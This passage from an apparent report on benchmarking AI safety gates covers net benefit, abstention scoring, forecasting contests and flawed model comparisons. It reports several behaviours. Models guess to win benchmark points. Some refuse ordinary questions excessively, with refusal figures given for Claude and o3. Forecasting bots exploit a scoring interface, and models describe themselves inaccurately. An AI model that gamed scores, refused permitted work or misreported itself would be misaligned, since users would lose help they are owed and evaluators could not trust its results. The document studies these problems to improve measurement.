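| Predictor, threshold 0.2 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Predictor, threshold 0.1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Chat agent | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

If an evaluator tested the predictor only at 0.5 and reported the share of harm caught, the agent would look better, catching 80% to the predictor's 60%. At 0.1, the predictor would look better, catching 90% to the agent's 80%. Neither comparison is informative without the false alarms, and none of the predictor's three settings beats the agent in both columns. Which system is preferable depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm.

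### Net benefit

Doctors have a measure for exactly this trade-off. *Net benefit* counts the harms that a system catches and subtracts the false alarms, after giving them a smaller or larger weight according to the threshold t:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of harmful actions blocked (true positives), FP is the number of harmless actions blocked (false positives), and n is the total number of actions.

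The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the meaning of a threshold. Let L be the loss from a harmful action that goes ahead and D the cost of delaying a harmless one. Blocking an action with a probability p of harm saves pL on average and costs (1 − p)D. A company that starts blocking at p = t must consider the two equal at that point, so

tL = (1 − t)D, and D/L = t/(1 − t).

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For the upload, a threshold of 0.5 means that a leak is as bad as one needless delay, and a threshold of 0.1 means that it is as bad as nine needless delays.

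With the figures above, the predictor's net benefit at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.06 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.04. At 0.1 it is 0.09 − 0.15 × (1/9), or about 0.073. The agent's verdicts stay the same, but the weight on its false alarms changes:

| Threshold | Predictor | Chat agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | −0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.070 |

At 0.5 the predictor is clearly better, even though the agent catches more harm. The agent's net benefit is negative there, so the company would do better with no gate, since 9 needless delays outweigh the 8 leaks it catches if each is equally bad. The agent is slightly ahead at 0.2, and the predictor is slightly ahead at 0.1. An evaluator who tested only 0.1 and 0.5 would have missed the agent's lead at 0.2, so it makes sense to plot net benefit over the whole range of reasonable thresholds. Doctors call this plot a *decision curve*.

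At 0.1, the predictor catches one more harmful action than the agent, which is worth nine delays, but causes six more delays. It therefore leads by the value of three delays per 100 actions. If it had missed one more harmful action, it would have lost. Ten harmful actions are far too few to support a conclusion about such a small difference.

A small difference can also look larger in different units. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the gap between two models changes if the researcher measures the benefit to the untreated instead of the treated. In the upload example, this means counting the harmless actions allowed and subtracting the leaks, which raises the predictor's lead at 0.1 from 0.003 to 0.03 but doesn't change the order. Reporting the lead as numbers of leaks and delays avoids the ambiguity.

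**Choosing the threshold.** *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and the same must be true of companies. The people who will bear the consequences should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

The predictor's figures in the table use a new threshold in each row, while the agent gave its verdicts once, perhaps based on a quite different trade-off between leaks and delays. A fairer test would include in the agent's instructions for each run how many delays are as bad as one leak. If the agent adjusts its verdicts, it will have several points on the plot instead of one.

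**The share of harmful actions** also affects the result. Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real work does. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the company's actions is harmful, and both systems keep the same rates of catches and false alarms. At a threshold of 0.1, the predictor's net benefit becomes −0.009 and the agent's −0.003, so the agent now does better than the predictor, but both are worse than no gate. A good predictor would probably not keep the same rates, because it would give lower probabilities if its context included the fact that harm was rare. The evaluator should tell both systems the real share of harmful actions and weight the results by that share.

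Net benefit helps a company choose which gate to install now, but it doesn't replace the other scores. Although Assel and colleagues describe it as proper, it isn't strictly proper at a single threshold, because it doesn't measure how far a probability is from that threshold. A company that may change its threshold later, or combine the risks of many actions, also needs to know whether the probabilities are calibrated.

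### Error rates and the share of questions answered

All these calculations assume that each system gives an answer. Chat agents sometimes say "I don't know" or refuse, and the Scientist AI's guardrail sometimes returns "noprediction". The simplest way to score an abstention is to give it no points, like a wrong answer. Most benchmarks do this, which encourages systems to guess when they are unsure, because a guess might earn points and an abstention can't.

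In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, abstaining is never the best choice. Any guess with some chance of being right, such as a random guess at someone's birthday (about 1 in 365), has an expected score above zero. They argue that developers who train and select models for such tests end up with models that guess instead of admitting uncertainty. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including the knowledge test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

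OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's own models, both now old. It uses their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*).

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
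| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Incorrect, among questions attempted | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini gave more correct answers than OpenAI's newer model, but also nearly three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI has an interest in the argument because the newer model looks worse under the usual grading, but the figures support it. Even a penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

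The newer model was wrong on 54% of the questions it attempted and o4-mini on 76%, but o4-mini attempted twice as many, probably including harder ones. If o4-mini had answered only the 48% of questions it was surest about, and all its correct answers had been among them, it would have been wrong on 50% of those. These error rates therefore don't show that the newer model knows more. For a fair comparison, both models have to answer the same share of questions.

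A predictor's probabilities make it easy to compare it with a chat agent at the same share of questions answered. Suppose that the agent answers 60 of 100 questions about whether a statement is true and gets 6 wrong (10%), while the predictor gives a probability for all 100 statements and is on the wrong side of 0.5 for 20 of them (20%). The agent's error rate is half the predictor's, but the agent left 40 questions unanswered. When the evaluator keeps only the 60 statements where the predictor's probability is farthest from 0.5, the predictor gets 4 wrong (7%), which is better than the agent. Repeating this for every possible share gives a curve of error rate against the share answered. A chat agent that states no confidence has only one point on this plot, as it did on the plot of harms and false alarms.

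This method works when a system abstains because it is uncertain. The guardrail's "noprediction" should also count toward the share of unanswered questions, but it does not indicate uncertainty.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the grading of existing benchmarks and telling the model about the change. The instructions would tell it to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects

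p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

This is net benefit with answering in place of blocking and wrong answers in place of false alarms, so an evaluator can use one threshold and one formula for both kinds of test.

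National exams in India and some American tests have penalized wrong answers, and researchers had already tried such penalties on language models. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the instructions. If the instructions leave out the penalty, a model's score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution suits the penalty the grader uses. On the SimpleQA figures, with t = 0.5, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A program that always wrote "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either. But neither model was told about the penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had been.

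Stating several thresholds also tests how well a chat agent estimates the reliability of its answers. If the agent follows an instruction to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be correct. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. The test suits chat agents because they don't have to state their confidence as a number. The instruction would be useless for a predictor, so the evaluator applies the same threshold to its probabilities afterwards.

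Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm from a mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the users. This objection is reasonable for a general knowledge test but weaker for the upload gate, where one company knows how harmful mistakes are in its own application. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and how uncertain the model was.

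**Abstentions at a gate.** When a system controls an action, an abstention has a real consequence, and the evaluator can score that consequence. Suppose that another chat agent judges the 100 actions. It blocks 6 harmful and 3 harmless ones, and refuses to judge 10 more, of which 3 are harmful. Its net benefit depends on what the company's software does after a refusal:

| After a refusal | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
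|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| The software blocks the action | −0.010 | 0.079 |
| A person decides correctly, at half the cost of a false alarm | 0.010 | 0.081 |

The agent's replies are identical in all six cases. If leaks are much worse than delays, letting actions go ahead after a refusal loses much of the benefit of the agent's caution. If leaks and delays are equally bad, blocking after every refusal is worse than having no gate. The same calculation works for "noprediction", so the evaluator only has to find out what the software will do and doesn't have to invent a score for it.

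### A contest in which everyone submits probabilities

FutureEval, a series of contests run by Metaculus, avoids most of these conversions by requiring every participant to give probabilities. People and AI forecasting programs (bots) answer the same questions about future events, and Metaculus scores their forecasts with proper scoring rules once the answers are known. Some questions ask for the probability of "yes", some for a probability for each of several options, and some for a probability distribution over a number, such as the price of gasoline.

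The main comparison is between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. If the event happens, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

which is the difference between the two logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Because both teams face the same question, its difficulty cancels out. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that Metaculus chooses the bot team by its scores on other questions, so a bot can't get into the team through lucky answers on the questions used for the comparison.

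In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the correct outcome 50.0% and giving it 49.9%. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer result is statistically a tie (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could have a real advantage of several points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A second contest, ForecastBench, produced similar evidence, according to its organizers' 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

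These results matter for the comparison with a predictor because many of the bots use ordinary chat models. Metaculus's own standard bots search for news, reason in text and give a percentage, repeating this five times and combining the results. Chat models can therefore produce useful probabilities when the software around them is good, and a bare percentage from a single prompt may not be the best they can do.

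Forecasters who give the same form of answer may still work under different conditions. In the spring season, the professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and saw none of those forecasts. Against the other Metaculus bots, Metaculus's GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting. That difference was larger than the one between the bot team and the professionals that season.

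The interface also gave the bots an advantage in scoring. Bots submit their distributions through software, while people draw theirs by clicking on a screen. On some questions whose answer had to be a whole number, bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers, producing a row of spikes that a person could not easily draw. This raised the bots' scores without improving their forecasting. When Metaculus found this, it converted the questions to a format with a separate probability for each possible number. The software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots are not penalized for their worst answers.

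### What a probability-only rule leaves unmeasured

Even when every forecast must be a number, participants can abstain by skipping a question. A skipped tournament question scores 0. Metaculus's *peer score* compares each forecaster with the others, and 0 is the average, so someone who expects to do worse than average on a question can gain by skipping it. In its *baseline score*, a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0, so a safety benchmark that copied this would score every refusal as a probability of 0.5.

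*Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which introduced the original contest, required each bot to publish a rationale but said Metaculus would not score it for the prize. A bot that gives a good probability for a bad reason therefore scores as well as one that gives the same probability for a good reason. This may matter a great deal for a safety gate, because a bad reason can fail on the next case.

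Very small risks are hard to assess in a forecasting contest. Metaculus doesn't accept yes-or-no forecasts below 0.1%, so it can't distinguish a system that correctly estimates a risk at 1 in 10,000 from one that estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design is meant to respond to such differences. Even with a lower limit, an evaluator would need many thousands of questions to see a few of the rare events happen.

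The organizers of a forecasting contest can wait to see whether an event happens, but if a gate blocks the upload, nobody learns whether it would have exposed the customers' data. Scoring only the actions that went ahead would leave out the actions the system rated most dangerous. An evaluator needs cases where the right answer is already available, such as simulated uploads to addresses with known owners, or has to let some actions through in a closed test environment.

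Finally, FutureEval does not test whether a chat model acts on its own forecasts.

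## Comparisons that misled

Researchers have reached wrong conclusions when comparing AI systems because of the tests themselves. Nobody has yet published a safety comparison between a finished predictor and chat agents, but most of the causes of these past mistakes would affect a predictor too.

### LLaMA-65B and three versions of MMLU

In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. One of its four tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta had published an MMLU score of about 64% for LLaMA-65B, the largest model in its first LLaMA family. The leaderboard's code gave the same model 49%, below the 53% it gave Falcon-40B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi. These results made Falcon appear better than LLaMA on general knowledge and made Meta's published score look badly inflated.

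Neither was true. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three programs were in use for the same questions, and that each decided differently what the model had answered:

- **The original code**, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would rather have written something else.
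- **HELM**, from Stanford, lets the model write and gives a point only if it writes the correct letter.
- **The Evaluation Harness**, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of complete answers, meaning the letter followed by its text. The leaderboard used this one.

Hugging Face ran all three on the same models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
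|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scores clearly higher than Falcon-40B with the original code or HELM, and LLaMA-30B also beats Falcon-40B. The Harness reverses both results. It also lowers LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and raises Falcon-7B's by 10, so applying the same correction to every score would not have fixed the table.

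The leaderboard treated every model the same way but still ranked them in the wrong order. The probability a model assigns to a complete answer depends partly on the answer's wording and length, and this affected some models much more than others. The prompts also differed slightly between the programs, but Hugging Face compared only whole programs, so its figures don't show how much of the change came from the prompts.

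Volunteers then rewrote the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated its scores. Hugging Face did not claim that the original method was best, because limiting the model to the four answer letters may help weak models too much. A year later, MMLU scores from different sources were still hard to compare, so Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard with standard prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

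People found the error when they compared the leaderboard with Meta's paper. Anyone could have made this comparison before publishing the table, by running one model with a known score through the new code. A predictor has no known score, but an evaluator can first run a well-known chat model through the software and check that it gets its usual score.

### Diffusion models under tests for word-by-word models

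Most language models write one word after another, while *diffusion language models* refine a whole text at once. Researchers designed almost all existing safety benchmarks for the word-by-word kind. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models looked very safe when given only ordinary test prompts, but much less safe under tests that took account of how they work.

The high scores were therefore poor evidence of safety. Mo and colleagues tested only diffusion models, so their results don't show that diffusion models are less safe than word-by-word models.

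A predictor could also get a high score because the benchmark doesn't test for its faults. Benchmarks for chat agents test for the ways chat agents fail, such as giving in to a persistent user. The Predictor keeps no record of earlier queries, so a user can't sway it by persistence alone. But it might give quite different probabilities to two wordings of the same claim, or treat a false record in its context as fact, and a benchmark made of users' requests might not reveal either fault. Before using an old benchmark on a new kind of system, the evaluator can list the ways the new system could fail and check whether the benchmark has items that would detect each one. If it has none for a particular failure, a good score is not evidence that the system avoids that failure.

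### Hallucination rates in the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. Two of the tests measured *hallucination*, meaning invented facts. One asked about real people, and the other was SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. No model could search the web.

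The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often. A reader who overlooked these refusals and compared only hallucination rates would have concluded that the Claude models were more truthful, because they gave far fewer false answers. Comparing only correct answers would have favored o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct replies about people.

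OpenAI reports that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers on SimpleQA. In an invented example, one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Their hallucination rates are 15% and 50% of all questions asked, but each model is wrong on half the questions it answers.

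Equal ratios don't prove equal knowledge either, because o3 attempted far more questions. The Claude models also did not always refuse the questions they were likely to get wrong. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and was right on only 25% of those it answered, while Opus 4 refused 62% and was right on 50%. Uncertainty was not the only reason for refusals. Sonnet refused, on privacy grounds, to say where a well-known YouTuber had married.

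The test about people also penalized long replies, because its grading counted a whole reply as a hallucination if any detail was wrong. A biography with ten independent facts, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 40% chance of containing an error, compared with 5% for a reply with one fact. A predictor that judges one statement at a time would benefit greatly from this rule without being more accurate.

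In the same exercise, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on a test of resistance to attempts to obtain forbidden content. OpenAI's researchers read many of the failures by hand and judged that most of the difference came from errors by the automatic grader. In one item, a landlord asked how to hide discriminatory motives from tenants. The grader counted Sonnet's outright refusal as a success but Opus's answer as a failure, even though Opus gave only lawful criteria such as credit history.

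OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it had better access to its own models and knew them better. It gave specific examples:

- **Choice of items.** For a test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that misled particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed these to every model. The Claude models beat o3 on this test, but OpenAI had expected that, since nobody had searched for the Claude models' weaknesses.
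- **Missing features.** OpenAI's models accept a separate message for the developer's instructions, which the Claude models lacked, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. When it was included in a test of whether a math tutor could avoid giving away answers, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75.

Anthropic's half of the exercise had similar problems in the other direction, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report. Most of Anthropic's tests passed tool use and other steps as plain text, contrary to OpenAI's advice for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the results. In these tests, o3 refused unnecessarily in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Which company's models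 seemed overcautious therefore depended on whether the questions were about obscure facts or extreme situations. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic said designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

A program that refuses every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the companies could have seen the problem with this measure before testing any model. OpenAI largely avoided the problem by reporting refusals alongside correct and incorrect answers.

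Refusals have since become harder to handle. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The model refused some test prompts, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered others in its place. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the article puts the fallback rate at 100%, so a score recorded for Fable would have been Opus 4.8's. An evaluator can detect this only by recording which model produced each reply.

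### Personality questionnaires

Many researchers have given language models questionnaires written for people and compared the resulting profiles. They have described models as agreeable, risk-averse or politically liberal, and treated consistent answers as a sign that the profiles were real.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, the study of response bias that *GYROval* cites, traced most of the differences between 56 models to a habit of choosing one end of the scale. Their model of an answer x is

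x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e.

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response bias and e is noise. The sign k is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for an opposite item such as "I keep my cool". The trait moves the answers to opposite items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If F is the average answer to items of the first sort and R the average answer to their opposites, the two quantities are

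θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

For example, a model answers 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The first answer alone suggests that the model is very anxious. The second is reverse-scored as 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which suggests that it is very calm. The formulas give θ = 3, the midpoint of the scale, and b = 1.5.

A questionnaire without reversed items can't separate the trait from the bias, and the bias makes the questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers were less consistent when a larger share of the items was reversed, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. When nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models scored high on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, with values from 0.85 to 0.96. When half the items were reversed, their consistency fell to about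 zero.

The same thing happened with choices between lotteries. If the risky option is always labelled B, a model that tends to pick B regardless of content will appear risk-seeking. A safety benchmark that always puts the harmless option in the same place would have the same flaw.

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to everything, is only part of the explanation, since some models leaned towards disagreeing. Larger open models were not significantly less biased than smaller ones. Commercial models were less biased, with an average bias of 0.23 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person, but only ten commercial models were tested. Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk, and they don't conclude that models have no stable dispositions.

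After the correction, the models' personality scores clustered near the middle of the scale, and most of the apparent differences between the models disappeared. A ranking based on those differences would have depended on which items the researcher chose.

Ranking models by their questionnaire scores can even get the order backwards. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then measured their behavior in related tasks. They checked the models' reference letters for sexist language and compared the neighborhoods the models recommended to Black and white users. Scores for sexism and racism had strong negative correlations with the matching behavior, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show the most prejudice in the tasks.

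The questionnaires had passed some standard checks. Rewording the items changed the models' answers about as little as it changes people's, and scores on related tests were correlated as expected. But when the order of the answer options was reversed, only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism questionnaire stayed the same.

Better questions do not necessarily make a model's self-report match its behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a questionnaire about things that language models do, such as refusing too often, with about half of its direct items reversed. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of their replies. For caution, the correlation was −0.14, even though people and judge models largely agreed about which models were cautious. An evaluator should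 therefore measure a chat agent's caution from its replies rather than by asking the agent.

**Prompt artefacts** can also cause errors. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) told 13 small open models to answer as one of five fictional people, and varied the prompt in ways that should not affect the answers. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols for the options (from 1–5 to A–E, for example) changed the answers more than rewording the question did. For many items, such changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of person did. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and none of the models reasoned before answering, so stronger models may be less affected.

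Researchers still disagree about how much of a profile is real. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports "coherent and relatively stable" profiles but does not check them against behavior. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) finds that the profiles contain stable information about each model but also change with the language and the form of the answer. A stable profile isn't necessarily real, because Meyer and colleagues found that the response bias was also stable within each model.

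Their formulas can also check for bias in a benchmark of probabilities, where the middle of the scale is 0.5. The evaluator asks for the probability that the upload will expose customers' data, then for the probability that it won't. If a chat agent answers 0.7 both times, its bias is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 − 0.5 = 0.2, and its answers don't show which outcome it considers more likely. A predictor that answers 0.12 and 0.88 has zero bias, although both probabilities may still be wrong.

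### Wrong rankings and wrong gaps

The MMLU scores and the questionnaires on prejudice ranked models in the wrong order. The hallucination rates and the faulty grader mainly exaggerated the gap between o3 and the Claude models. Diffusion models were not ranked, but they seemed safer than they were.

A simple sum determines whether a distorted test changes the order:

measured gap = real gap + (shift for system A − shift for system B).

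With the original MMLU code, LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B. The Harness lowered LLaMA's score by 14.8 points and Falcon's by 3.1, which put Falcon 3.9 points ahead. If both scores had fallen by 14.8 points, LLaMA would still have led by 7.8.

Rankings are most likely to reverse when the scores are close. In the audit of API and website scores, two GPT models 1.3 points apart on BBQ changed places, whereas the map-reduce scaffold almost eliminated a 38-point gap in sycophancy without reversing it. A company that only needs to choose the safer gate can tolerate an error in the size of the gap. But if the predictor costs more to run, the company also needs to know how much safer it is, because an exaggerated gap could lead it to pay more for little extra safety.

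### Testing the test before publication

An evaluator can test whether rankings are stable by changing one part of a benchmark at a time. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this with five safety benchmarks and 13 open models in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the scale, and tried all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer graded those same replies, so differences between scorers could not come from the models.

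The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the replies to its prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers put the figure for the same replies between 12% and 45%. A rate that close to 100% is itself a reason for caution, because it leaves almost no room for one model to score as safer than another.

Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points compared with 9.9), but this was true of only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The rankings followed the pattern the sum predicts. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, while one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. The set also included three models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse, which made the least safe models easier to identify than they would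 be among ordinary products.

The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning. A benchmark about customer data uploads would fall under privacy, so its designer should be especially reluctant to trust a single scorer.

Testing a few trivial programs takes even less work. One could refuse everything, another always call an action unsafe, and a third always choose the first option. If any of them gets a good score, the benchmark rewards something other than safety. Five of the 56 models in Meyer and colleagues' study behaved much like such a program, answering all 300 items of a personality questionnaire with the same number.

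A check can expose a flaw in a test only if it changes the flawed part. Meyer and colleagues varied the prompting in ten ways, and the link between reversed items and consistency appeared every time, so an evaluator who varied only the prompt would have mistaken the bias for a stable trait. A second grader can also share the first one's faults. In the 25-model study, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so an evaluator who used only judge models would have trusted the questionnaire much more than the human ratings justified.

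## Designing a comparison that separates system from interface

Rerunning a benchmark with one part changed can expose a fault in the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much of a gap between a predictor and a chat agent comes from the systems themselves, because they differ in both training and interface. To separate these causes, the evaluator needs a *crossed* design, in which each system takes the same items through each interface.

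### The protocol

1. State the claim. "The predictor recognizes harmful uploads better than the chat agent" is a claim about two systems. "The company will leak fewer files if it installs the predictor" is a claim about a product, and it depends partly on the software around the predictor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, warns that claims about AI systems often don't match what the benchmark measured. Gringras registered a set of items as a sycophancy test, realized later that they tested factual knowledge about AI, and had to add a new set.
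2. Write each item in parallel forms, one as a statement to judge and one as a situation in which to act. Both forms need the same facts and the same definition of harm. Chen and colleagues also balanced their safe and unsafe pairs, with 25 for each combination of four kinds of fact and three settings (code repositories, data and access control), so no single kind of danger could dominate the score.
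3. Plan to test every system through every interface it can support, and to repeat each test. Encarnación and colleagues compared the disagreement between the API and the website with the disagreement between repeated runs on the same route. Repeated runs gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of the questions, so some disagreement between two interfaces is only noise.
4. Fix the cost of a leak relative to a delay, the threshold that follows from it, and the levels of effort. Set aside separate items for trying out prompts.
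5. Preregister the grading and a *margin of equivalence*, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. To preregister is to deposit a dated plan in a public archive. The plan should say who or what grades each reply and how refusals and unreadable replies count.
6. Report a profile, with a separate score for each property and interface, and "not applicable" wherever a system could not take the test.

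The evaluator completes the first five steps before collecting any results. Some of the plan will still change. Gringras published a log of nine deviations from the plan, four of which were later corrected. One remaining deviation was a configuration error that limited the scaffolded calls to 1,024 output tokens instead of the planned 2,048. Readers can see both the plan and the log, so they can judge whether the error matters.

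### A worked two-by-two example

Suppose that every item concerns a proposed action, such as the upload of customer records. In the first interface, the system states the probability of harm and passes if its answer is on the correct side of the threshold. In the second, the system controls the action, and it passes if it carries out a harmless action or stops a harmful one. The chat agent does this with its tools, and the predictor does it through a scaffold. These are the invented percentages of items passed:

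| | Answers with probabilities | Acts | Loss from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Chat agent | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| Predictor's lead | 8 | 10 | |

An evaluator who tested each system only in its usual form would compare the predictor's 90 with the chat agent's 70 and report a 20-point gap, but both the system and the interface differ between those two tests.

The table allows the evaluator to change one at a time. Start from the chat agent acting, at 70. Replacing it with the predictor raises the score to 80, and then letting the predictor answer with probabilities raises it to 90. On this route, the system accounts for 10 points and the interface for 10. The evaluator could equally change the interface first, from 70 to 82, and then the system, from 82 to 90. Now the interface accounts for 12 points and the system for 8. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution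 is to average them:

system effect = ½ × [(90 − 82) + (80 − 70)] = 9
interface effect = ½ × [(90 − 80) + (82 − 70)] = 11.

The two effects always add up to the original gap because the scores of 82 and 80 cancel out. Here, the systems differ by 9 points, less than half the gap in the native comparison (each system in its usual form).

If the test has 500 items and the four results are independent, the standard error of each effect is about 1.7 points, so neither effect is likely to be due to chance. But if the wording of the items handicaps the predictor equally in both interfaces, the estimated system effect still includes that handicap.

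### What an interaction would mean

An *interaction* is a change in the gap between the systems when the interface changes:

interaction = (90 − 82) − (80 − 70) = −2.

The predictor's lead is two points smaller when both systems answer with probabilities. This interaction has a standard error of about 3.5 points, twice that of the system effect, so its true value could easily be zero. To measure the interaction as precisely as the system effect, the evaluator would need four times as many items.

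A large interaction would make the average misleading. Suppose the predictor scores 90 when it answers and 60 when it acts, while the chat agent scores 75 and 70. The native gap is still 20 points, of which the formulas attribute 2.5 to the system and 17.5 to the interface. The systems look nearly equal only because the 2.5 averages the predictor's 15-point lead when answering with its 10-point deficit when acting. The evaluator should report both gaps and say that neither system is better overall.

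*SameFact* found an interaction of this size, 40.9 points. GLM was 4.9 points more sensitive to safety facts than Mistral when both gave verdicts, but 36.0 points less sensitive when both chose freely.

Two interfaces may also be too few. Qwen and MiniMax were within three points on verdicts and in free choice, so a two-by-two comparison using those interfaces would have shown almost no difference between the models. But Chen and colleagues found them 22 points apart at a checkpoint where they had to issue the exact action or stop. If a company plans to use a system at such a checkpoint, the evaluator should test that interface too.

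### Setting a margin of equivalence

A test with few items will often find no significant difference between two systems, even if one is much safer. To conclude that the systems are about equally safe, the evaluator needs evidence that any difference is small, which an *equivalence test* can provide. In the usual version, two systems count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin the evaluator treats as negligible.

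Gringras's study set a margin of 2 points in either direction. The ReAct scaffold's average loss was 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.19. The interval excludes zero, so the loss was probably real, but it lies entirely within the margin, so the loss was too small to matter by the standard set in advance. Some changes on individual benchmarks were larger, however. Each of the three scaffolds was tested on four benchmarks, and only 4 of those 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test.

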